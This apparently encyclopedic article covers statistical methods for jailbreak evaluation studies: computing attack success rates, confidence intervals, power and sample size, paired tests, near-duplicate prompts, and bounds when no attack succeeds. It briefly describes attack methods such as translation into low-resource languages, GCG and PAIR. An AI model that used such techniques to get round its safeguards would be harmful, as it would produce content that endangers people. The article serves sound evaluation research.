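# Statistical power and researcher degrees of freedom in jailbreak evaluation studies

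## How a jailbreak study produces an attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as malware or a plan for fraud. An attacker may present the request as part of a story, or translate it into a language that the safety training barely covered. Automated attacks use a search algorithm or a second language model to reword the request until the model complies. Researchers who test an attack, or a defence against one, usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. They use ASRs to rank attacks and models, and to argue that a defence works.

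An attack success rate (ASR) depends on a series of decisions and partly on chance. Two careful teams can test the same attack on the same model and report different rates because they chose different requests, allowed a different number of attempts, or defined success differently.

### Existence proofs and measurements

Jailbreak testing is a form of red teaming, which the 2023 US executive order on AI defined as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). A red team that finds one working attack has proved that a vulnerability exists, regardless of sample size. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many categories of harmful request, in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends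 Report*. One working technique per system is enough to support that claim, if the responses really are harmful.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents lessons from Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 AI products. One is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking. A benchmark compares models on a common set of requests, while a red team can look for kinds of harm that no dataset yet covers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell from a single harmful response how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce harm again, or why it worked.

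Finding out how often an attack works, or which of two models is easier to break, requires measurement. AISI found that the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by the estimated cost of jailbreaking them reliably under identical conditions, and the costs differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A different expert or a second run might have given different values for either figure. An attack success rate (ASR) can vary in the same way, and the statistical problems of jailbreak research arise in these measurements.

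### One request, followed through a study

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One of their 50 requests asks for a letter to a person's employer that ruins the person's reputation with false accusations. The request in its original wording is called a base prompt, and it represents one of the attacker's goals.

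Researchers first choose which base prompts to test. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, that leaves out duplicates and near-duplicates. For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compiled 100 requests in ten categories, writing 55 themselves and taking 45 from older lists. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that most of the common datasets hold between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and that many papers test only part of one, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, often with little explanation of how they picked them. Some studies are larger. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covers 7,826 requests. The choice of prompts also introduces chance, since another equally reasonable list would have held some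 easier requests and some harder ones.

The attack then turns the base prompt into the text that the model receives. In the case followed here, a program translated the request for a letter into four languages with little training text and sent all four versions. Attacks have settings, such as the number of languages or the rounds of rewording. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that many papers report ASRs for only a few of these settings, and often compare a new attack with a single configuration of an old one. Many attacks also involve chance, because a random search or a second language model writes the candidate prompts, and another run would produce different ones.

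The translated requests went to Vicuna-7B, the target model. The term "target model" also covers the system prompt, the standing instruction an operator places before the user's message, and the settings that govern how the model generates text. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token. One setting, the temperature T, controls the conversion by making a token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score. If a model has only two possible openings, and at temperature 1 has a 90% chance of starting a refusal and a 10% chance of starting a compliant answer, the chance of the compliant opening drops to about 1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 25% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the compliant opening never appears.

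For Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they ran. Chao and colleagues set it to 0, which according to Beyer and colleagues is the dominant choice in jailbreak research, although chatbots in ordinary use sample their answers. At temperatures above 0, a pseudo-random number generator makes each draw, starting from a number called the random seed. With the same seed, settings and hardware, the same prompt should give the same response. Nguyen and colleagues set the seed to 0, which helps others reproduce their run, but it is still only one of many possible runs. Each prompt has a per-prompt success probability, the chance that one sampled response to it counts as a success, but a single response gives only a yes or a no.

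A judge decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a keyword rule, a trained classifier or another language model. The simplest judge in the study counts any response without typical refusal phrases as a success. Once the program had turned it back into English, Vicuna's answer to the request for a letter was a garbled restatement of the request, apparently because the model treated the task as translation. The restatement counts as a success under this rule, though no attacker could use it. A judge's accuracy is described by its true positive rate, which is the share of truly successful responses that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate, which is the share of truly unsuccessful responses that it labels as successes. Calculating either rate requires a correct label for each response, and people do not always agree on one. The three experts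 who labelled 200 attack prompts and responses for Chao and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time.

The last step turns labels into a rate. Each request had produced four responses, one per language, and under the keyword rule a request counted as a success if any of the four passed. For n base prompts with up to K responses each, the formula is

ASR = (base prompts with at least one response labelled a success) / n.

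All 50 requests passed, so this attack has an ASR of 100% on Vicuna. The denominator is the number of requests, not the number of responses or attempts, although the phrase "attack success rate" suggests otherwise. The result is a one-shot ASR if each request gets one attempt (K = 1) and a best-of-K ASR if K is larger. Best-of-K ASR is usually higher because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed.

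Chance matters because studies are often small. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. With 50 base prompts, the result of a single request changes the ASR by two percentage points, so chance results on a few requests can create or hide a difference between two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary between runs, so they do not claim that the differences they report are statistically significant.

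*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls these choices researcher degrees of freedom. They are defensible decisions in collecting, analysing and reporting data that can change the result and often go undisclosed. The paper's simulations covered four common ones, including adding participants after a first look at the data and dropping an experimental condition. A researcher who used all four would find a "significant" effect in 61% of datasets that contained no effect, compared with the nominal rate of 5%.

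Psychology is the comparison here because it met the problem early. Flexible analysis and small samples left it with published findings that other laboratories could not replicate. Journals made this worse by selecting for significant results, as Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) describes. The remedies psychologists adopted include preregistration and multiverse analysis. Preregistration is a time-stamped public record of hypotheses, methods and analysis, made before data collection. Multiverse analysis runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results.

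### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, start by asking whether a new jailbreak with an ASR of 65% is better than an older one with an ASR of 40%. They compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. The difference describes the patients in the trial. Concluding that the treatment would help other patients is an inference from a sample to a population, and it requires at least a significance test. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, and side effects or cost may count against it even if the inference holds.

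In a clinical trial, the survival rate among participants is an estimate, and the rate in the whole patient population is the estimand. Researchers running a jailbreak study have to define their estimand, and Chouldechova and colleagues propose doing so with a probabilistic threat model. The model specifies which responses count as undesirable, as decided by an ideal judge. It also specifies a distribution over base prompts, which are the harmful requests the claim is about, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. Together with a rule for combining attempts, these define a probability. For example, the one-shot estimand is the probability that a request drawn from the distribution gets an undesirable response on a single try. The study itself uses a real judge instead of the ideal one and a finite list of requests instead of the distribution.

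A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which anybody could measure without error but has nothing to do with safety. The distribution over requests is harder to specify. The 100 requests in Chao and colleagues' benchmark were chosen to cover ten categories of misuse, not drawn at random from what attackers send to chatbots. A significance test on such a list supports a claim about similar requests, but whether the claim extends to other requests is a matter of judgement.

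Two ASRs can support a comparison only if they estimate comparable quantities, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A medical study could not show that a new treatment is better by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. Jailbreak papers make similar comparisons. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, one attack had 392 sampled responses per request in which to find a success, while the other had only one.

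Studies also differ, in ways that are easier to overlook, in how they combine results across templates. If template A works on five of ten requests and template B works on the other five, the ASR is 100% when the attacker may use whichever template works for each request, but 50% when the study reports the best single template. Researchers have published both kinds of figure under the name "Top-1". The ASR also depends on whether they chose the template using the requests they scored or separate ones, because a template picked for its success on one list will tend to do worse on another.

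Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar problem. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may mean only that the benchmark's requests about adult content were milder. Benchmark designers rarely calibrate difficulty across categories. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests reflected what users ask.

Besides comparable estimands, a comparison of ASRs needs measurement validity, meaning that each ASR measures its estimand accurately. The choice of requests can undermine this validity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large study of 17 jailbreaks, which reported that models complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests without a jailbreak. The study's highest ASR on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, was for political activities, and it concluded that the models were vulnerable there despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova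 and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's usage policy. They found one request whose answer would clearly violate the policy, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly harmless. Answering borderline or harmless requests does not show that a model is unsafe. Judges can also undermine validity, especially when they make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

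Even an identical procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has included a benchmark's requests in a new model's training data, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in that model as in the old one.

A larger sample fixes none of these faults. Statisticians distinguish reliability, which is how much an estimate would vary if the study were repeated, from validity, which is whether the study measures the right quantity. A study that tested 10,000 requests with a judge that counts garbled restatements as successes would produce a precise but wrong attack success rate. Power analysis addresses only reliability. Once the estimand and the judge are sound, researchers can use it to calculate how many requests to test, and many published comparisons used fewer than they needed.

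## How many prompts are needed to tell two success rates apart

Suppose one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 base prompts and another succeeds on 60 of a different 100. Chance alone could produce that gap, because one list may happen to hold easier requests. How likely this is depends mainly on the number of prompts, and researchers can calculate it before running the study.

### The uncertainty of a single rate

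The calculation treats the tested prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of harmful requests, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls a super-population. If an attack succeeds on a fraction p of that population, each sampled prompt gives a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, and a result of this kind has variance p(1 − p). The ASR is the average of n such results. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, so the ASR has a standard error of

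SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between a study's reported ASR and the true rate, p. Researchers do not know p, so they substitute the observed ASR. The standard error is largest when p is 50%, and halving it takes four times as many prompts. With one response per prompt, the formula already includes the randomness in the model's sampling.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts. The ASR is 50%, with a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 42.0% to 58.0%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method based directly on the binomial distribution, gives 41.7% to 58.3%. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 75 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 75 or fewer would. So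 even with 150 prompts, which is more than many studies use, the attack's true success rate on such requests could still be well under half or well over half.

The two intervals nearly agree here because the sample is fairly large and the rate is in the middle. With 2 successes on 50 prompts, an ASR of 4%, the textbook interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the exact interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. The textbook method assumes that the measured ASR follows a symmetric normal distribution around the true rate, but the binomial distribution is lopsided near 0 or 1. The method also calculates its standard error from the same few successes, so when a sample happens to contain too few successes, the interval is too narrow as well as too low, and with no successes it has zero width.

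Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets of each size for every rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%.

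They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that a normal test would not reject, with the standard error computed from that rate instead of the observed one. For 2 successes in 50, its limits are 1.1% and 13.5%. The exact interval is also safe but usually wider than necessary.

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10% of 40 papers on language model safety evaluation used any statistical method to analyse the ASR. That figure includes descriptive measures such as precision and recall, and formal tests were rarer still. Recent papers that do report intervals use different methods. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen a model's input, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates lie near 0 or 1. *Systematic Evaluation of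 Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses intervals based on Student's t-distribution for 250 yes-or-no labels per model. At that sample size they are almost identical to the textbook interval, so they work well for mid-range rates and badly for very low ones.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

A comparison carries the uncertainty of both rates. Let the true ASRs be 50% and 60%, and let each attack have its own random sample of 100 prompts. A significance test measures the observed gap against the gaps that chance would produce if the two attacks were equally good. With a common rate of 55%, the standard error of the gap is

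√( 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 100 ) = 7.0 percentage points.

At the usual 5% threshold, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points. The true gap is 10 points, and observed gaps scatter around it with a standard error of 7, so about 30% of them exceed 14. The study therefore has a power of about 30%, and a team that ran it would usually miss the difference. In about 7% of such studies, the weaker attack would get the higher score.

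To find the sample size for a chosen power, researchers turn the calculation round:

n per attack ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / δ².

Here δ is the true gap, 1.96 sets the test's false positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets its power at 80%. For success rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives about 390 prompts per attack. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect, which is about 198/√n percentage points when the rates are near 50%.

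| Base prompts per attack | 95% margin on one ASR | Minimum detectable effect, separate prompts | Minimum detectable effect, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 | 28 | 21 |
| 100 | ±10 | 20 | 15 |
| 400 | ±5 | 10 | 8 |
| 520 | ±4 | 9 | 7 |

All values are in percentage points and assume 80% power and success rates near 50%. The last column also assumes that both attacks are run on the same prompts and produce different results on 30% of them.

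The sizes in the table are typical of the field. According to Beyer and colleagues, AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, HarmBench 400, StrongREJECT 313 and JailbreakBench 100. Papers that use only part of a benchmark have tested 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. With 40 separate prompts per attack, the minimum detectable effect is 31 percentage points, and with 159 it is 16. Rates further from 50% vary less, so smaller gaps are detectable, but these can still be large relative to the starting rate. If the ASR starts at 10%, a study with 100 prompts per attack could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 25%.

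Researchers have to choose the value of δ themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on testing AI coding systems, recommends using the smallest difference that would change the decision at hand and writing it down before the results arrive. Using the observed gap as δ afterwards is circular, because the resulting "power" only restates the p-value. When no formula fits, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) proposes simulation. The researcher assumes plausible true rates, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and runs the planned test on each. The estimated power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction.

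A non-significant result from a study with low power is not evidence that two attacks are equally good. If one attack succeeds 50 times out of 100 and another succeeds 60 times out of 100, the p-value is 0.16. A Bayesian analysis of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, gives a probability of about 92% that the attack with 60 successes is better. That may be enough for a developer choosing which attack to investigate first, but it is well short of a firm ranking.

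Power also falls when a study corrects for making many comparisons. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* compares all 21 pairs of its seven models and finds 14 significant differences. Because the study is exploratory, it does not correct for the number of tests. If all seven models were equally vulnerable, about one of the 21 tests would be significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 21, and keeping 80% power at that threshold takes nearly twice as many prompts.

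### Testing both attacks on the same prompts

Part of the noise comes from giving each attack its own list. If both attacks face the same 100 prompts, an easy prompt helps both and a hard one hinders both, and the difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that the results of attacks A and B look like this:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 40 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 20 | 30 |

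The ASRs are again 50% and 60%. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the prompts on which the attacks disagree. If the attacks were equally good, the 30 disagreements should split about evenly. With b prompts on which only A succeeds and c on which only B succeeds, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (10 − 20)² / 30 = 3.33,

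which gives a p-value of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for the unpaired test. An exact version, which compares the 10–20 split with 30 tosses of a fair coin, gives 0.10 and is safer when disagreements are few. The result is still not significant, but pairing has raised the power from about 30% to about 45%. For 80% power the study needs roughly 235 prompts, so 470 attack runs in place of 780.

Pairing helps more when the attacks agree more often. In Miller's notation, it reduces the variance of the difference by 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two attacks' chances of success on the same prompt. If the attacks disagreed on only 20% of prompts, about 155 prompts would be enough. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on half the prompts, and the study would again need 390. Researchers can estimate the rate of disagreement from a pilot run or from results that earlier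 papers released.

Small gaps still take many prompts to detect. Miller calculates that a paired comparison of two models needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference on each question, but the conditions Miller describes give 1/12, which would lower the answer to about 730. Yes-or-no results are noisier than the continuous scores in this example, so detecting a 3-point gap between two attacks that disagree on 30% of prompts takes about 2,600 prompts.

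Pairing works only if both attacks face the same test. Jarmak describes an experiment that looked paired because the task names matched, but a review found that one of the two systems had received an altered copy of the code it was to work on. The equivalent fault in a jailbreak study would be using a different system prompt or judge for each attack. Pairing also requires the label for every prompt, which readers can't recover from two published percentages. Even authors who have the labels often ignore the pairing. Machado and colleagues ran each model on AdvBench prompts with and without changes such as an added safety instruction, then compared the scores with the Mann–Whitney test, which treats them as two independent samples.

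Guan and colleagues (2024) reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier models. In a reanalysis, Beyer and colleagues checked whether the public benchmarks alone could support that claim by comparing o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts estimated by measuring pixels in a published figure. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded correctly to 274 of 313 harmful prompts and Sonnet to 247, a clear difference (p ≈ 0.004). On XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, the counts were 232 and 222, and the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.12). The claim requires both improvements, so Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public data cannot establish it. They add that Guan and colleagues' findings as a whole remain sound because larger internal datasets support them.

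Both tests in the reanalysis were unpaired, although the two models had answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 made 18 mistakes and Sonnet made 28. If Sonnet also failed every prompt that o1 failed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.002. If they shared no mistakes, it would give about 0.14. Whether the difference on XSTest is statistically significant therefore depends on the per-prompt labels, which a bar or point in a figure cannot show. Without pairing, 250 prompts are too few to reliably detect the observed gap of 4 points, because the minimum detectable effect near a 90% rate is about 7.5 points.

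### When prompts are near-duplicates

These calculations all treat prompts as independent, but some benchmarks contain many versions of the same request. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, removed semantic duplicates from several lists, partly by hand and partly automatically, which reduced AdvBench's 520 prompts to 58 distinct behaviours. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses a subset of 50 distinct prompts to avoid this repetition, citing bomb-making requests as an example.

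If a model refuses one request for bomb-making instructions, it will probably refuse the next one too, so the second prompt adds little information. Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster. They measure the similarity of results within clusters by the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if prompts in a cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. With m prompts in each cluster, the variance of the ASR grows by a factor called the design effect:

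design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more a model's score varies when test problems share templates. A small language model answered sets of 100 school mathematics problems that a program generated from templates. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 percentage points. When each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary confidence intervals had the same width in both cases, so the nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time on the ten-template sets.

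The value of ρ for jailbreak prompts is unknown. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. AdvBench has about nine prompts per distinct behaviour. If ρ were 0.74, its 520 prompts would be worth about 75 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect for an unpaired comparison would rise from 9 points to 23. If ρ were 0.037, they would be worth about 400, and the minimum detectable effect would barely change. These figures assume clusters of equal size, and a few very large clusters would reduce the number of equivalent independent prompts further. Requests that differ only in wording seem closer to the mathematics variants than to separate programming tasks, but an attack that is sensitive to wording would lower ρ.

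The choice between 520 repetitive prompts and 50 distinct ones also depends on ρ. If ρ is high, using the smaller set loses little precision and saves about 90% of the computation, but if ρ is low, it discards most of the information. Duplicates also change what the ASR estimates, because a behaviour that appears twenty times counts twenty times in the average.

Researchers who keep the duplicates can correct the standard error. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add to the ordinary variance a term for every pair of results in the same cluster:

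SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the results for two different prompts in one cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over all such pairs in both orders. If prompts in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. For a paired comparison of attacks, the same formula applies to the difference on each prompt.

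The correction needs enough clusters to work well. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still too narrow in small simulated datasets, while a Bayesian model of the clusters did well. In Qiu's test with only ten templates, resampling whole templates produced intervals that contained the true value 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary interval with a value of ρ from earlier data brought coverage for one-attempt scores close to the intended 95%. A jailbreak benchmark could publish such a value once enough attacks had been run on it.

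### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power has a second cost besides missed differences. In the example of 50% against 60% with 100 separate prompts each, only observed gaps above about 14 points reach significance. The true gap is 10, so every significant result in the right direction overstates it. Gelman and Carlin (2014) called this a magnitude error, or Type M error, and used Type S for a significant result with the wrong sign. Card and colleagues brought both ideas into research on language models. For the same two attacks, the exaggeration shrinks as the number of prompts grows:

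| Separate prompts per attack | Power | Average gap among significant results (true gap: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 25 points |
| 100 | 30% | 18 points |
| 390 | 80% | 11 points |

Selection causes the problem, since the average over all studies, significant or not, would be close to 10. If journals or authors prefer significant results, readers see mostly the inflated ones. Jailbreak papers seldom run significance tests, so selection works differently there. An author who publishes whenever a new attack comes out ahead by any margin adds only about one point to the average gap in the 100-prompt example. Waiting for an impressive margin has much the same effect as selecting for significance, and picking a favourable subset of prompts adds a separate bias.

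Button and colleagues (2013) argued that small samples were undermining neuroscience, because a significant finding from a low-powered study is less likely to be true and gives a less accurate estimate of the effect size. Suppose that 100 teams each test a new attack, that ten of the attacks are 10 points better than the old one, and that the other 90 are no better or worse. At 30% power, the teams find three of the real improvements, while a 5% false positive rate yields four or five spurious differences, so only about 40% of the significant results are real. At 80% power, the share is about 64%.

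Card and colleagues collected claims of improvement on GLUE, a popular group of language-processing tests, and compared the average claim with the smallest improvement each test could reliably detect. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test items, the average claimed improvement was 0.57 points and the smallest detectable improvement was 1.02. On WNLI, which has 147 items, the figures were 1.72 and 5.26. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. Most of those test sets were far larger than jailbreak benchmarks, but the researchers who used them were also looking for much smaller differences.

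### The case for small studies

The main defence of small prompt sets is that they need less compute, an argument that Beyer and colleagues present even though they favour larger datasets. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find text to append to the request, needs 256,000 forward passes per prompt at its default settings, plus 500 backward passes, which each take more compute. Running this one attack on one model takes about 13 million forward passes for 50 prompts and about 100 million for 390. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, needs less compute but can still take 60,000 forward passes per prompt. Many university groups cannot afford to test hundreds of prompts across several attacks and models, and requiring it would keep them out of the field.

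Small studies are enough to detect large effects. Beyer and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used 50 prompts to show that attacks tailored to each model can reach very high ASRs. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts, the exact lower limit for its true rate is 93%, by the formula for unanimous results in *Breaking the Assumptions*. Distinguishing such an attack from one that works half the time does not require 390 prompts. But studies of this size are too small for the common case in which a new attack beats a strong older one by five or ten points.

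Choosing prompts carefully might reduce the number needed. Beyer and colleagues mention a project that approximated models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test of more than 15,000 questions, from about 100 of them. But the project chose those questions based on how earlier models had answered each one, and a new kind of jailbreak may succeed on different prompts from the old ones.

Private subsets also create extra work for other researchers. If one paper tests 40 prompts and another tests a different 50, a third team cannot compare their published ASRs and has to run both attacks again. Beyer and colleagues therefore propose that each new benchmark include a small, fixed development split alongside the full set. Researchers would try out ideas on the split and use the full set for their main claims. Mazeika and colleagues had already divided HarmBench into 100 behaviours for development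 and 410 for testing, mainly to stop researchers from tuning an attack on the prompts that later measure it. A shared split helps prevent this tuning and makes results comparable across papers. If authors release their labels, every paper can also compare its results with earlier ones prompt by prompt.

Beyer and colleagues' main concern about their proposal is that reviewers may come to accept results from the small split as sufficient, leaving nobody a reason to run the full set. They want benchmark documentation to state which claims each tier can support. Even with the full sets, small differences are hard to detect. With paired results and 30% disagreement, 400 prompts reliably detect a gap of about 8 points, so a claim about a smaller gap would need prompts from several benchmarks. Anyone who pools benchmarks has to remove duplicates first, because the lists overlap. Of the 45 older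 requests in JailbreakBench, for example, Chao and colleagues took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition.

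## What zero observed successes can show

The best-defended models now resist most attacks, so researchers increasingly have to interpret success rates close to zero. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". When a test ends with no successes, the ASR is 0% and the textbook confidence interval has zero width, even though the next request might still succeed.

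### The rule of three

Suppose an attack works on a fraction p of a large population of requests. It fails on one randomly drawn request with probability 1 − p, and on n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a test of 100 requests would still find nothing 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result, meaning one with no successes, would occur only 5% of the time:

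(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about

p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it for medical readers in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one request in 174. A model that passes the whole benchmark could still comply with about six of every thousand similar requests, which matters when an attacker can send thousands.

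This bound is one-sided, because only the upper limit is in doubt. The upper limit of a two-sided exact interval is higher, about 3.7/n, or 0.71% for 520 prompts. A single success raises the one-sided limit to about 4.7/n. To support a claim of "over 99%" blocked with 95% confidence, a developer would need 299 attempts with no successes, or 473 with one.

Engineers have the same difficulty with parts that have never failed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Quigley and Revie (2011), who objected that the usual estimate assigns zero probability to failures that have not been observed, which is inadequate for anyone trying to avoid risk.

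The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test of how often an evaluation system accepts a signal that is not there. The test found no such errors in 20 components, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 13.9%. Dividing the same data by component and operating regime gives 54 units and lowers the limit to 5.4%, although the test covered no additional components. The paper bases its safety verdict on the 20 components.

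### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound doesn't tell a regulator how much more to trust a model that has passed a test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio. Suppose the model's harm rate, the share of requests that produce a harmful response, is either an unacceptable p_u or an acceptable p_s. The ratio is the probability of a clean result at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

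Λ₀ = [ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model is unsafe. After 520 clean prompts, the odds are 0.07 times their starting value, so a reader who began with a 50% belief that the model was unsafe would end at about 7%.

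If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts are weak evidence because both models would probably pass, the worse one with a 59% chance and the better one with a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is only 0.77, so the same reader's probability that the model is the worse one would fall from 50% to 44%.

To reach a chosen ratio τ, a study needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ]

clean prompts. The number grows in proportion to 1/p_u, as Kaur's calculations show:

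| Unacceptable rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Λ₀ from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts to halve the odds | Clean prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Clean prompts to exclude the rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 138 | 458 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 299,572 |

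Excluding a harm rate and changing a belief about it are different standards. A study that finds no harmful responses to 299 prompts excludes a harm rate of 1%, but it lowers the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate only by a factor of 4.5, because even a model with a 0.5% rate would produce that result just 22% of the time. Both standards take fewer prompts to meet than a comparison of two models. By Kaur's calculation, detecting that one model has half the 1% harm rate of another takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

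Zero successes on 520 prompts would only weakly distinguish a model that complies 0.1% of the time from an acceptable model that never complies, with a likelihood ratio of 0.59. A critic could object that any test would struggle to separate two models whose rates differ by half, because they are nearly alike, but widening the gap to this extent helps only a little.

The required ratio depends on the loss from a mistake. Kaur's rule is to release a model when the expected loss from releasing an unsafe one is no greater than the expected loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. If the loss from an unsafe release is L times the loss from a delay, and the prior odds of an unsafe model are O, the required ratio is τ = 1/(L × O). A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts with no successes for a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097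 for a rate of 0.01%.

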